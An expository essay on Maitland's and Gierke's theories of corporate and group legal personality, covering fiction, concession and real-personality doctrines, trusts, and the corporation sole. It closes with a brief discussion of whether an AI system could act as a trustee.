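# F. W. Maitland's theory of group personality and AI legal personhood

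## What is a legal person, and what did Gierke claim about groups?

Frederic William Maitland (1850–1906) was an English legal historian who held the Downing chair of law at Cambridge and wrote, with Frederick Pollock, the standard history of early English law. In his last years he asked whether lawyers who call a city, a company or a university a person are describing something that exists or only pretending. He came to this question largely through the German jurist Otto von Gierke (1841–1921), who held that organised groups really are persons.

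A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and lawyers call them natural persons. Suppose a university buys a field from a farmer, and the deed names the university as the buyer. The vice-chancellor who signs the deed does not become the owner, and neither do the professors or students, so none of them can sell a share of the field when they leave. After they have all gone, the university will still own the field, and nobody will have had to transfer it to their successors. If the university fails to pay, the farmer can sue the university but has no claim on a professor's house. The university can also let the field to one of its own professors, and the lease will be a contract between two parties. A corporation aggregate is a group of people that the law treats in this way, as one person distinct from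 its members.

Maitland called both men and corporations "right-and-duty-bearing units". He observed that many legal statements about x and y hold whether x and y are two men, two corporations, or one of each. Some do not, because a corporation cannot, for example, marry. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926), the American philosopher John Dewey proposed making Maitland's phrase the whole definition of "person" in law. The word's meaning in psychology or morals would then be irrelevant, just as a dry wine need not share the properties of dry solids. By this definition, the university is trivially a person. Gierke and Maitland were concerned with the dispute over why a group can be such a unit at all.

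### Fiction, concession and real personality

Nineteenth-century jurists had three main theories of how a group can be a legal person. On the fiction theory, only human beings are really persons, and a group is a person only by legal pretence. On the concession theory, a group becomes a person when the state grants it personality, for example by charter. On the real-personality theory, an organised group is already a person, and the law recognises its personality rather than creating it. For centuries most lawyers held both the fiction and concession theories, which are compatible because the first is about what a group person is and the second is about where it comes from.

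Maitland told the history of that pairing in his introduction to Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age* (1900), which he also translated. Medieval lawyers found little to work with in the Roman law texts. No passage in the Digest, the sixth-century compilation of Roman legal writings, directly calls a corporation a *persona*, let alone a *persona ficta*, a fictitious person. Gierke credited that phrase to Sinibald Fieschi, a canon lawyer who became Pope Innocent IV in 1243. Innocent's typical corporation was a cathedral or collegiate church, and he held that such a body is a person only by fiction. He reasoned that a fictitious being can neither sin nor commit a legal wrong, so he forbade the excommunication of corporations. His fellow lawyers did not accept his view on legal wrongs, and medieval communities continued to be held liable for theirs.

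Another consequence appears in Gierke's account of Baldus, a fourteenth-century Italian jurist. Baldus saw that a government's acts bind its successors, because the real debtor is the commonwealth, which never dies. But he held that a power an emperor had delegated did not survive that emperor. He reasoned that the Empire has no mind and therefore no will, so the will behind the delegation was the emperor's own and ended when he died.

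Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German scholar of Roman law in the early nineteenth century, gave the fiction theory its strictest form. In his version, the university can own the field but cannot know, intend or do anything. Its officers act for it as a guardian acts for an infant. Maitland admired the choice of guardianship over agency, because somebody has to appoint an agent, and if the corporation could do that, there would be no reason why it could not do much else. Scoffers replied that Savigny had filled the legal world with "hopeless idiots and their State-appointed curators". On this theory, it is absurd to punish a corporation, and a corporation can outlive its last member. Since its property belongs to no real person, the state may also supervise the guardians as an administrator would, whereas it would act only as a judge over a natural person's property.

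The concession theory holds that no group is a person without the prince's permission. This follows if a group is a person only by fiction and only the prince may make legal fictions. Lucas de Penna, a medieval jurist whom Gierke cites, stated the second premise as the fifty-ninth of sixty-seven imperial prerogatives he listed: only the prince can feign what is not so in truth (*solus princeps fingit quod in rei veritate non est*). David Runciman and Magnus Ryan, who edited *State, Trust and Corporation*, a modern collection of Maitland's essays, call groups' dependence on the state's approval one of the more restrictive aspects of the doctrine.

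The argument depends mostly on the added premise, a claim about political authority that has little to do with groups. A lawyer who thought that custom or the courts could make fictions might accept Innocent's view and still deny that groups need a charter. Princes had reasons to prefer the stronger version. They already claimed a right to suppress unlicensed associations, and this version let them add that such an association could not, by the nature of things, be a person.

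The fiction and concession theories also fit together less well than their long association suggests. Dewey quotes the lawyer Machen's 1910 objection that a corporation cannot be both created by the state and fictitious, because whatever the state creates is real, just as an artificial lake is a real lake. If the objection is right, the concession theory can survive only without the fiction theory. *Fixing the misalignment of the concession of corporate legal personality* (Hardman 2023) defends a position of this kind, in which the state grants legal personality to the firm as economists understand it, which is already real.

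By 1900 Maitland thought that the concession theory had "notice to quit" and might take the fiction theory with it. He relied mostly on statute. The Companies Act of 1862 had allowed any seven people associated for a lawful purpose to form a corporation. After that, he argued, the state made corporations only in the sense that it makes marriages, by setting the formalities. American courts had gone further and treated some groups as corporations that had skipped the formalities but traded as if they were incorporated. Maitland's forecast was too confident about the fiction theory. According to *Ernst Freund as precursor of the rational study of corporate law*, economists who wrote about the firm until recently either ignored its separate legal personality or dismissed it as a convenient fiction or a source of confusion.

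Maitland distinguished the fiction theory from a view that often goes by the same name, which he called the Bracket Theory. On this view, a corporation's name is shorthand for its members, like a bracket in algebra, and the members are only human beings bound by contract. Savigny's theory assigns the corporation's rights to a fictitious person, which is like a ward with no mind of its own, whereas the Bracket Theory assigns them to the members. The joint-stock company made the Bracket Theory attractive because it so closely resembles a large partnership, and Rudolf von Jhering, an eminent scholar of Roman law, adopted the theory. Gierke had to answer both this view and Savigny's.

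### Gierke's group person

Gierke's main work, *Das deutsche Genossenschaftsrecht*, appeared in four volumes between 1868 and 1913. The title means roughly "the German law of fellowships", and Gierke used *Genossenschaft* for groups ranging from the archaic village community to the modern joint-stock company. Maitland translated one section of the third volume, about a twentieth of the work published by then.

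The book was part of a dispute over Roman law. From the late fifteenth century, German lawyers had adopted Roman law in the form Italian commentators had given it. In the nineteenth century one school of jurists, the Romanists, worked to purify that inheritance, while the Germanists tried to recover the native law it had displaced. Georg Beseler, who later taught Gierke, attacked Savigny's theory of corporations in 1843, arguing that German fellowships had never fitted the Roman scheme. The historian Ron Harris says the wider debate emerged in the last third of the nineteenth century and intensified when Germany began to draft a civil code (abstract in Legal History Blog, *Harris on Transplantation of Legal Discourse on Corporate Personality from Germany*, 2007). Gierke was among the loudest critics of the first draft, which he thought far too individualistic.

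He traced the problem to Roman law. In his view, Roman jurists understood the individual citizen and the state, and used legal fiction to construct everything else from those two. They had no place for a group with a life of its own. Medieval German towns did treat the community and the individual as equally real persons of different kinds, but nobody there had developed the practice into a theory, so it gave way to the doctrine of trained Italian jurists.

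In Maitland's summary of Gierke's alternative, the German fellowship is "a living organism and a real person", with "body and members and a ...". It wills and acts through the people who are its organs, as a man does through his brain, mouth and hand. Gierke therefore denies Savigny's claim that the fellowship is a fiction, and the Bracket Theory's claim that it is a symbol or a collective name for individuals. He also denies that it is part of the state's machinery, against those who regard a corporation as a creature of the state.

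Calling a company's directors its "organs" rather than its servants had practical consequences. In countries that had adopted Roman law, an employer who had chosen his servants with care was generally not liable for acts he had not ordered. A company whose directors published a libel might therefore escape liability if they were its servants, but not if they were its organs, because then the company itself had published the libel. Maitland counted it "no small triumph" for Gierke's side that the new German Civil Code used the term "organ". English lawyers could ignore the question because English employers were liable for their servants' wrongs in any case.

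A group's will, as something beyond the wills of its members, is harder to define. Gierke drew partly on the history of assemblies. Medieval jurists held that a people or a church council exercised its rights collectively, not one by one, and could do so only in a properly constituted meeting that followed the required forms. The majority's vote there counted as the act of the whole. Gierke thought that these writers had every element of a real group personality but failed to combine them. Instead, they treated the people as a sum of individuals and divided the state into two persons, ruler and people, who held rights against each other by contract.

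Gierke defended the doctrine largely on legal grounds. In a long book of 1887, he examined the law as it was applied in his day and argued that legislatures and courts fell into contradiction or plain injustice whenever they followed another theory. This is evidence that lawyers do well to treat groups as if they had wills, but it does not settle whether groups have them. Maitland himself raised the doubt that perhaps "all this is metaphor", like the personification of a ship or a storm. He offered the realist the reply that courts and markets use the idea of a group person every day, and that a mere figure of speech would fail under such use. This reply shows that the idea is useful, but someone who considers group persons a useful fiction could agree.

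Dewey objected to the assumption, made by Gierke and by Maitland in explaining him, that a thing must have some inner property, in this case a will, before it can be a legal person. Dewey wrote that there is no subject on which psychologists and philosophers agree less than the nature of will, and courts assign rights and duties without waiting for them to agree.

### The state and the one-man company

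Maitland also brought Gierke to English readers to argue that state and corporation are species of one genus, which is the main argument of his introduction to Gierke. Both seem to be permanently organised groups of people, and in ordinary speech both act, intend, have rights and do wrong. The state may be a very peculiar member of the genus, but Maitland thought it "a little behind the age of Darwin" to separate it completely from every other group without asking how the species originated.

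He had in mind historical cases such as the East India Company, a trading corporation that became the ruler of millions. Another English company became the puritan commonwealth of Massachusetts Bay while its charter was still new. Medieval lawyers could distinguish a state from a lesser community by whether the community recognised a superior, and communities in Germany and Italy changed from one to the other, in both directions, without anyone being sure of the date.

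Maitland used this to challenge philosophers of his day who ascribed a real will to the state. He asked on what ground anyone could then deny one to the Roman Catholic Church or the Jesuits. If no one could, he asked whether the one-man company must have one too. This was a business that one trader owned in substance, with six nominal associates to make up the seven members that the Act of 1862 required. Its real will would have to be distinct from the wills of the trader and his "six humble associates".

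Maitland left the question open, and it is awkward for Gierke. The realist whom Maitland imagines draws the lower limit of group life between the partnership and the joint-stock company. The one-man company is a joint-stock company in form, so by that test it seems to be a real person, although only one human being's wishes count in it. A realist can accept this, but then he must allow that a group can have a will even when only one member's wishes count. Or he can look past the legal form to how the members actually live and decide together, but then registration does not make a company a real person, and some registered companies are persons only in name. Those who would rather dissolve every company into its shareholders also face a difficulty, because Maitland doubted that they could stop before the same analysis dissolved the state.

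Maitland's interest in such questions was older than his reading of Gierke would suggest. Philpott's *Bibliography of the Writings of F. W. Maitland* (1996) lists a lecture on the corporation aggregate that Maitland gave at Liverpool in 1893. After the introduction he pursued these questions in five essays. "The Corporation Sole" (1900) and "The Crown as Corporation" (1901) deal with an oddity of English law, which treats certain offices held by one person at a time, such as parish parson or monarch, as corporations. "The Unincorporate Body", written after the House of Lords decided the Taff Vale trade union case in 1901, and "Trust and Corporation" (1904) deal with groups that did without incorporation because trustees held their property for them. The fifth, "Moral Personality and Legal Personality", was a 1903 lecture at Newnham College, Cambridge, and the only one of the five he wrote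 for non-specialists.

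## Did Maitland think that a group is a real person?

Maitland came closest to stating his own view in his Newnham lecture, "Moral Personality and Legal Personality". His *Collected Papers* lists it as the Sidgwick Lecture for 1903, but it must be later. Maitland opens with a remark that Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, had "lately" made in the House of Commons, and he cites a newspaper of 23 April 1904 for it. Near the end he complains about a House of Lords decision on the Free Church of Scotland from August 1904. Runciman and Ryan reprint a college report that puts the lecture in October, so October 1904 fits the evidence.

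Balfour had called trade unions corporations. Sir Robert Reid, a lawyer on the opposition benches, interrupted to say that they were not, and Balfour answered, "I know; I am talking English, not law." Reid was right about the law, since the unions had never been incorporated. Maitland wanted to know why Balfour's usage was still good English.

Maitland also quoted A. V. Dicey, the constitutional lawyer who had given the same lecture the year before. Dicey said that people who bind themselves together for a common purpose create a body that differs from its members "by no fiction of law, but by the very nature of things". Maitland had waited a long time for such an eminent English lawyer to say so. He thought William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority whose chair Dicey held, would have attributed the difference to a legal fiction.

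Maitland thought that the less English people know of law, the more confidently they expect an organised group to be a right-and-duty-bearing unit. Even a shareholder dealing with the company expects to face a single separate party, a "not-yourself", that can pay or claim damages.

People had not always found this obvious. In the reign of Edward IV, the mayor and commonalty of Newcastle gave a bond, a written promise to pay, to the man who was then mayor, naming him personally. The court held it void because a man cannot be bound to himself. A modern lawyer would see two parties, the town and the man, but the judges did not separate the town from its head. Maitland found the same lack of separation in his own town, Cambridge, where Midsummer Common had always in some sense belonged to the burgesses. He could not say whether they had owned it as individuals or as a corporation.

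These cases are awkward for anyone who thinks that group persons exist by nature, because people lived in towns for centuries without clearly noticing a group person there. Kirby (2017), in *History, Law and Freedom*, points to Maitland's explanation in the *History of English Law*, which stresses the income that boroughs drew from market tolls. Presumably a town needs to be an owner in its own right once it has money that no burgess can take as his share. The history fits both the realist view that people slowly discovered something already there and the fiction theory's view that they slowly invented it.

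### France and the three propositions

Maitland took his main evidence from France, where people "take their legal theories seriously". The monarchy had worked for centuries to remove whatever stood between the individual and the state, and the Revolution completed this work. A declaration of 18 August 1792 said that a truly free state should allow no corporation within it, not even one that had served public education well. Village land then had to belong either to the state or to the villagers then living, because no other owner was possible.

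Partnerships for profit survived, and some French writers thought it odd that the state feared charities and learned societies more than people seeking profit. At the start of the twentieth century it was still a misdemeanour in France to belong to an unauthorised association of more than twenty people. A prefect's licence made an association lawful, but only the central government could make it a person. A statute of 1901 relaxed the law of association but distinguished sharply between religious groups and others.

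Suppose that thirty singers form a licensed choral society that the law does not treat as a person. If someone damages the society's piano, the society cannot sue, because the court recognises only thirty individuals. The owner of the hall they rent thought he was dealing with one responsible tenant, but now he has to pursue thirty people, some of whom have moved away. Maitland stressed this second kind of harm because it falls on outsiders, and the group can in practice avoid answering to them.

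From this experience he drew three propositions, which he numbered himself:

1. If the law lets people form permanently organised groups, common opinion will treat those groups as right-and-duty-bearing units. A lawgiver who refuses to do so misrepresents the facts.
2. Group personality is not purely a legal phenomenon. The lawgiver may smash a group, but if he tolerates it he must recognise its personality, or his rules will injure people both inside and outside it.
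3. For the morality of common sense, the group is a person, meaning a right-and-duty-bearing unit. Philosophers may explain this as an illusion, but they should not leave it unexplained.

The first and third propositions are about what people think, and a supporter of the fiction theory could accept both by adding that everybody feigns in the same way. The second contains the practical argument, for which Maitland had a recent British example. Most of the Free Church of Scotland had joined another church in 1900. The House of Lords gave the property to the small minority that refused, because the trustees held it for the church's original doctrines. Maitland wrote that "the dead hand fell with a resounding slap upon the living body", because the law had held a living group to its founders' views after the group had changed its mind.

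The "must" in the second proposition is open to challenge. The legal historian W. S. Holdsworth, in *Maitland Reissued* (1937), accepted that groups have a real life and that this disproves the fiction theory. But he thought that it has no logical bearing on the concession theory, and he suggested that Maitland's failure to say so clearly was a weakness. A state that believes groups are real may have more reason to insist on authorising them, since real groups can threaten its peace and the liberty of individuals. Maitland partly allows for this, because his lawgiver is still free to suppress a group. But he rules out tolerating a group for years while denying that it exists, because of the damage this does. Holdsworth's point about logic does not address that reason.

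### One person more than the members

Maitland then expressed the claim as a formula. He argued that even a French lawyer who dislikes talk of group wills has to admit that if *n* men unite in an organised body, jurisprudence "must see *n* + 1 persons", unless it treats the group as merely separate individuals. When seven people form a company, eight persons can own property, sue and owe money. If two members sell their shares to one newcomer, the company has six members, but it is still one additional person with the same debts. The formula does not imply that the additional person resembles the others, and it is compatible with every theory of what that person is.

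Maitland thought it enough for "the mere lawyer" to treat the group as real in the way that a philosopher who believes everything is ultimately mental still treats a lamp-post as real and walks round it. But people dislike being told that they are dealing in fiction, even one they cannot avoid, and Maitland added that such an unavoidable fiction is "somehow or another very like the simple truth".

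This argument has the same gap as the realist's appeal to the daily use of group persons in courts and markets. Navigators cannot do without the equator, and many statements about it are true, yet no line runs across the sea. Maitland's last example bears on the further question of what makes statements about a group true.

### The debt of Nusquamia

Maitland asked his audience to imagine that a sovereign state, Nusquamia, has borrowed their money and is talking of repudiating the debt. He chose a state because he wanted a moral question that legal technicalities would not confuse. The example is also difficult for the concession theory, since no higher state gave Nusquamia its personality. The creditors will be righteously indignant, and Maitland thought they ought to be. He asked whether "Nusquamia owes you money" can be converted into a series of statements that impose duties on human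 beings now alive.

If Nusquamia has 1,000 citizens and owes you £1 million, the obvious way to convert its debt into debts of individuals is to say that each citizen owes you £1,000. Over the next year 40 citizens die or emigrate and 60 are born, leaving 1,020. If the original shares stay fixed, the emigrants and the estates of the dead still owe you £40,000, and the babies owe nothing. If the shares adjust, each baby owes you £980.39 at birth, emigrants owe nothing once they leave, and everyone who stayed owes £19.61 less without having paid you anything. Nobody thinks of a national debt in either of these ways. After a century or so all of the original 1,000 will be dead and, interest aside, Nusquamia will still owe you £1 million.

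Maitland also considered the reply that the citizens owe the money "collectively", which he called "the smudgiest word in the English language". He said that if no citizen owes anything, the citizens together owe nothing, because the largest collection of zeros is only zero. This does not follow, because a collection can have a property that its members lack. A thousand people can fill a theatre that none of them could fill alone. A better objection is that the membership changes. This year's 1,000 citizens and next year's 1,020 are different collections. Anyone who says that the debt passes from one to the other has to explain what connects them, and the natural answer is that both are Nusquamia.

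After giving this example, Maitland said only that if anyone could do the conversion, it was well worth doing carefully. He did not claim that it is impossible, or that the philosopher must accept the group as an "ultimate and unanalysable" moral unit, as a man is.

### Hart's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Definition and Theory in Jurisprudence* (1953), his inaugural lecture at Oxford, argued that disputes of this kind start from the wrong question. People ask what a corporation is, look for an object that matches the word, and end up choosing between a real person, a fictitious one and a collection of individuals. Hart proposed instead to explain whole sentences that contain the word. *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)*, an essay on his work, distinguishes two ways to do this. One is to give a synonymous sentence without the troublesome word. The other, for the many cases where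 that is impossible, is to state the conditions under which the original sentence is true.

Hart's illustration was a trick in a card game. A beginner who asks what a trick is needs to learn that when all four players have put down a card, the rules give a point to whoever played the highest, and that player is said to have taken the trick. He does not need to be shown anything on the table besides the cards.

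Nusquamia's debt can be treated in the same way. Nusquamia owes you £1 million if its legal rules allow certain officials to borrow on the public credit, those officials borrowed £1 million from you, the rules require whoever now holds office to repay it out of taxes, and nobody has done so. These conditions involve only human beings, their actions and the rules they follow. No citizen owes a share of the debt under these conditions, so Maitland was right that it cannot simply be restated as the debts of individual citizens. But he had asked for a set of statements about individuals with the same meaning, and the lack of one does not show that there is an additional debtor.

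This seems to be a complete answer for ordinary company debts, but it works less well for the case Maitland chose, a state that may repudiate. Suppose that Nusquamia's parliament cancels the debt by statute. Its own rules no longer require anyone to pay, so one of the conditions fails, but you will still believe that Nusquamia owes you the money. A follower of Hart can probably find the missing rule in international law, or in the ordinary morality that requires countries to keep their promises. But if the rule comes from ordinary morality, then ordinary morality treats the group as the debtor, which is Maitland's third proposition. The remaining question is whether there is anything more to a group's being a debtor than being treated as one under such rules. Hart's method suggests that there isn't, and Maitland left the question to philosophers.

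### A committee that disagrees with its members

Christian List and Philip Pettit made a newer case against reducing groups to individuals, most fully in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They start from judgements, not debts, so their argument works even when the membership never changes. Suppose that a committee of three must decide whether to pay for repairs to a bridge. All three agree that it should pay if, and only if, the bridge is unsafe and the repair would work. They vote as follows:

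| | Is the bridge unsafe? | Would the repair work? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

By two votes to one, the committee holds that the bridge is unsafe, that the repair would work, and that it should not pay. These majority views are inconsistent, even though each member's own views are consistent. List and Pettit proved in a 2002 paper that the problem is general. Suppose a group must answer every question in a linked set like this one, using a procedure that bases its answer to each question only on the members' answers to that question. If the procedure also treats all members alike and all questions alike, it cannot guarantee consistent results whenever each member's views are consistent.

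A committee that wants to act sensibly therefore cannot decide every question by majority vote. It might vote only on the first two questions and let those answers determine the third. It will then pay for the repair, although two of its three members think it should not. Counting the members' opinions about paying will not explain why the committee paid. List and Pettit conclude that such a committee can be a group agent, a group organised so that it can form and act on judgements and aims of its own. They do not believe in any mysterious force besides the members. The members' judgements and the way they are organised determine what the group thinks, but the group's answer to one question can depend on the members' answers to others.

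This is a serious problem for the Bracket Theory, on which the group's name is shorthand for its members, because "The committee thinks we should pay" cannot be shorthand for what its members think about paying. It is a less serious problem for Hart. Anyone who knows the nine votes and the committee's procedure can work out the result, so a follower of Hart can say that the sentence reports the outcome of applying a rule.

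The argument also separates legal existence from having a mind. In *Salomon v Salomon*, decided a few years before Maitland wrote, the House of Lords held that a one-man company exists in its own right. The debts were therefore the company's, and its unpaid creditors could not recover them from the trader who had set it up. But if only one person's judgement counts, the group's verdict cannot differ from its members' verdicts in the way the committee's did, so List and Pettit's example gives no reason to credit the company with a mind of its own. Runciman and Ryan quote a remark by P. W. Duff, a scholar of Roman law, that the case is compatible with any theory "but is authority for none".

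### How far Maitland was a realist

There is a good case for counting Maitland on Gierke's side. Runciman (1997), in *Trusts and sovereigns*, describes him as "broadly approving" of the doctrine that associations have real personality. Kirby shows that Maitland's sympathy predated the late essays, and finds a vindication of realism in *Township and Borough*, his 1897 lectures. Kirby also suggests that a German reviewer's criticism of the *History of English Law* led him to return to Gierke. In 1900, a few months before the Taff Vale decision held a trade union liable for its strike, Maitland read a paper arguing that associations should have legal personality. Its Latin title means "a corporation can do wrong", which Innocent IV had denied.

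Maitland was more guarded in his published essays. In his introduction to Gierke, he wrote that the new theory was meant to be philosophically true, morally righteous, practically convenient, "historically destined" and "genuinely German", among other things, and he seems somewhat amused by the list. He allowed that realism might seem to have its head in the clouds, "though no higher perhaps than the Fiction Theory". He also left open whether the habit of treating groups as persons reflects "some deep-set truth" or only a remarkably stable human "propensity to feign". In "The Corporation Sole" he attributed the realist view to "many" people of his day without saying he was one of them. His plainest disclaimer is in the Newnham lecture, where he said, "As to philosophy, that is no affair of mine."

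Runciman and Ryan take these disclaimers seriously. They call Maitland "a dismantler of creeds" and think that he offered choices between kinds of truth and kinds of fiction, not a doctrine of real group personality. On their reading, he wanted lawyers to treat group persons seriously even if they are fictions. That is partly why he disliked the corporation sole, which made legal personality look frivolous. His successors were less careful. The political pluralists, including his pupil J. N. Figgis and the political theorist Harold Laski, used his work to argue that the state is one association alongside others such as churches and trade unions. Runciman (2000) says in *Is the State a Corporation?* that Maitland was nervous of these conclusions.

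Maitland hardly hedges when he says that people hold organised groups responsible before any lawgiver tells them to, or that a law which ignores this will hurt somebody. He does hedge about what a group is. Gierke had put a group will at the centre of his theory, but Maitland does not mention one in his three propositions or in the story of Nusquamia. He mentions a group's "real will" once in the lecture, when he says that French lawyers are reluctant to believe in it, and he does not say that they are wrong. He accepted Gierke's conclusion that group persons exist before the law recognises them, but he based it on debts, promises and blame, which do not require the group to have a mind.

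## Can a group, or an AI system, take part in legal life without being a person?

Maitland argued that a lawgiver who tolerates organised groups must recognise them as persons, or people will suffer for it. England looks like a counterexample, because in his day the London clubs, the Catholic and Nonconformist churches and the Inns of Court (the societies to which every barrister must belong) flourished without being legal persons. Maitland explained in "Trust and Corporation", and more briefly in "The Unincorporate Body", that they relied on the trust, in which trustees legally own property but must use it for someone else or for a purpose.

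Trusts began as a way round the land law of the fourteenth century. A landowner could not leave his land by will, and when he died his feudal lord could demand a payment from an adult heir or take the land's profits while the heir was a child. To avoid this, the landowner transferred the land during his life to perhaps ten friends as joint owners, who were to let him use it and follow his wishes after his death. When one friend died, the other nine still owned the land, so nobody inherited and the lord could claim nothing. The arrangement could continue indefinitely as long as the friends added new owners from time to time.

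The ordinary courts would not make the friends keep to the arrangement, because those courts treated them as the outright owners. Around the year 1400, people began asking the Chancellor, the king's first minister, to intervene, and he made trustees do what honesty required. The rules that developed in his court are called equity. Lawyers came to say that the same thing had two owners, with the trustee as the legal owner and the beneficiary as the owner in equity.

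### How a trust protects property

Strictly, the beneficiary has only a right against people bound to respect the trust. His right became almost as good as ownership because the Chancellor's court bound so many people. It bound the trustee's heir and anyone who received the property as a gift. By 1471 it also bound a buyer who knew of the trust, and later a buyer who would have known if he had made prudent inquiries. Only someone who paid for the property, with no reason to suspect a trust, could keep it.

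People very rarely bought land without learning that it was held in trust, because English buyers inspected the seller's deeds. Maitland thought this almost never happened unless a trustee had committed forgery, and nobody could claim to have bought a synagogue or a club-house without suspecting a trust. Buyers of movable goods did not have to investigate the seller's title like this, so a dishonest trustee could more easily sell goods to someone from whom the beneficiary could not recover them.

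In such cases the court lets the beneficiary follow the fund as it changes form. If a trustee sells a club's land for a banknote and uses the note to buy railway shares, the shares belong to the club in equity. If he mixes the club's money with his own and spends some of it, the court presumes, as far as it can, that he was honest and spent his own.

Suppose a trustee holds £10,000 for a club in a separate account, owes his own creditors £6,000, and goes bankrupt with £1,500 to his name. The creditors share the £1,500 and recover a quarter of what he owes them. The club loses nothing, because the £10,000 was never available to pay his debts, and a new trustee takes it over. If the club had lent him the money instead, it would be one creditor among several. He would have £11,500 to meet debts of £16,000, so the club would recover £7,187.50 and the other creditors £4,312.50.

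Suppose that before his bankruptcy he had secretly used £4,000 of the club's money to buy shares in his own name. The club could claim the shares, even though his creditors may have lent to him because he seemed to own the shares. If he had instead spent the £4,000 on a holiday, there would be nothing to trace, and the club would be an ordinary creditor for that sum.

### Groups behind a wall of trustees

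Maitland called the trust a "hard, exterior shell" for whatever lay inside it. If a thief robbed a club, the prosecutor accused him of stealing the goods of Mr A and Mr B, the trustees. If a neighbour disputed a boundary, Mr A and Mr B defended the case. No outsider needed to ask whether the club was a person. The members could organise themselves as they liked and change their constitution over many years without explaining it to a court. The Wesleyans, a Methodist church, ran a system so centralised that Maitland thought Rome might be proud of it, while other Nonconformist congregations governed themselves.

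Groups that used trusts also did not need the state's permission. Parliament would hardly have incorporated the Protestant dissenters in 1688, because incorporation was a mark of special favour. But once it stopped punishing them, they could put their chapels in the hands of trustees. Maitland had heard that some of the earliest deeds set out what should happen to the building if Parliament repealed the Toleration Act. Two centuries later a royal commission recommended that the London Stock Exchange become a corporation. The Exchange's members refused, partly because there had been talk of submitting their rules to a government department for approval.

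This history counts against the concession theory in practice. English judges repeated its doctrine that only the state can make a corporation, yet every one of them belonged to an Inn of Court, which had never sought incorporation and had managed well without it. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, did incorporate in 1871, mainly because of confusion over who owned treasure that had lain at the bottom of the Zuyder Zee, a Dutch bay, since 1799. Maitland compared this to a man buying a typewriter. He thought that the English had "made corporations without troubling king or parliament" while denying it. If he was right, England is not a counterexample to his claim about lawgivers, because its courts had given groups most of what legal personality provides under another name.

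Lawyers still had to say who the beneficiary was, since a club that is not a person cannot be one. They answered that the members owned the property together in equity and had contracted with each other to obey the rules. Maitland showed that a member's share would then be strange. In practice the member cannot sell it and his creditors cannot seize it. He loses it if he stops paying his subscription, and it shrinks whenever the club elects somebody new. Each election also requires a new contract between the newcomer and all the existing members, though none of them knows he is making it. When Parliament taxed property that passes on death, it could not sensibly treat every member as growing richer whenever another died, so it taxed clubs as if they were corporations.

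Charitable trusts did not need a beneficiary. A will that tells trustees to divide some money among the twelve poorest women in the parish creates twelve beneficiaries. But if it tells them to divide the income every year among the twelve women they think most deserving, no particular woman owns anything, and the trust serves a purpose instead of a beneficiary. The Attorney-General can sue if the trustees neglect that purpose. English courts did not generally allow trusts for purposes that were not charitable, but Maitland noted a case that upheld a trust to keep particular horses and dogs in comfort, even though nobody could enforce it.

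Maitland admitted that the trust had drawbacks. Trustees abused charities so badly that from 1853 a public body had to supervise them. Courts ruined honest trustees over technical mistakes, sometimes in suits brought by a friend's children. Yet until the middle of the nineteenth century, a trustee who pocketed the money committed no crime, because he was its legal owner and a man could not steal what he owned and possessed. Maitland also thought that tracing did "scanty justice" to the trustee's creditors.

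The harm most relevant to Maitland's theory fell on tradesmen. A merchant who supplied wine to a club might find that nobody owed him the price. The committee had no general power to make contracts for the members, and he had not relied on any individual's credit, because he thought of the club as a person. Maitland said scandals were rare, since members would probably behave as if the club itself were liable. Outsiders could therefore suffer the harm he expected when the law denies a group's personality, and their main protection was the members' sense of honour. The Taff Vale decision began to provide a legal remedy by making the union's trustees pay for its wrongs out of the property they held.

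### An office that could not be a person

These groups had no legal personality, but English lawyers had given it to the parish parson. They were trying to explain who owned his glebe, the land that went with the church. The parson used the land but could not leave it to his heirs, and the patron who had chosen him did not own it either. In the sixteenth century, lawyers began to call the parson a corporation sole, a corporation with one holder at a time. In "The Corporation Sole", Maitland asked what this supposed person could do.

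The corporation sole could not keep the glebe, the land attached to a parson's church, when the parson died. The freehold lapsed, and lawyers described the ownership as being "in the clouds" until he had a successor. An artificial person ought to be most useful in that gap, because it can go on owning the land until the next parson arrives.

The holder also could not transact with his own office. A parson could not lease the glebe to himself, because the judges saw the same man on both sides, and Maitland found no case in which a man had sued the corporation sole he was supposed to embody. He compared this with a case in which eight men sold a colliery to a company whose only members were themselves. The Court of Appeal treated that as a sale by eight persons to a ninth. The parson's corporation, which Maitland called a "mere ghost of a fiction", added no second person.

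Lawyers then applied the idea to the king, which Maitland thought did far more harm, as he described in "The Crown as Corporation". They said that the king in his official capacity never dies, but for centuries lawsuits stopped when a king died and had to begin again, until Parliament changed the rule. George III needed an Act of Parliament before he could hold some land as a private man. Tenants on one confiscated estate paid a customary fee whenever their lord died. Their lord was now a king who officially never died, so an Act of 1738 required them to pay as if he were a private person.

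Maitland thought these absurdities came from treating the king as a corporation, when the corporation was the organised nation he headed. Eighteenth-century statutes came close to this view when they described the national debt as owed by "the Publick", not the king. In 1840 an Act of Parliament also made the Postmaster-General a corporation sole, and Maitland asked what happened to the ownership of countless post offices when a Postmaster-General died.

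### Could an AI system be a trustee?

A club can do without legal personality only because its trustees are legal persons. Maitland insisted that under English law the owner of property is always a human being or a corporation. Human trustees could therefore hold a fund and invest it as software advised, without anyone having to treat the software as a legal person. But if the software replaced the trustees, the fund would have no legal owner unless the software was a legal person.

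Solum (1992) raised this question in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. According to *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, the first of his two thought experiments asked what the law might require before an AI could serve as an independent trustee. Solum thought the first question was whether the AI was competent to administer the trust. That starting point does not depend on Maitland or Gierke, but English courts had already faced a similar question about corporations.

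Lawyers once held that nobody could enforce a trust against a corporation, because the Chancellor acted on the owner's conscience and a corporation has none. Maitland called this a "precious deduction" from the fiction theory. The courts had dropped it long before he wrote, and corporations had become common trustees. Maitland does not say what changed the judges' minds, but they had also come to judge buyers by what a prudent person would have found out. A test of that kind can apply to an owner that does not feel guilt.

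Given this history, the lack of a conscience is a weak reason to reject an AI trustee. But a trustee needs more than competence. A corporation that loses its beneficiaries' money can repay them out of its own property, and a court can give orders to its directors. An AI that owned nothing might manage a fund better than any human being and still leave the beneficiaries with nobody to sue after a bad mistake. Even after corporations became acceptable trustees, many reformers of English charities preferred human ones, because they thought people were more conscientious when they acted in their own names.

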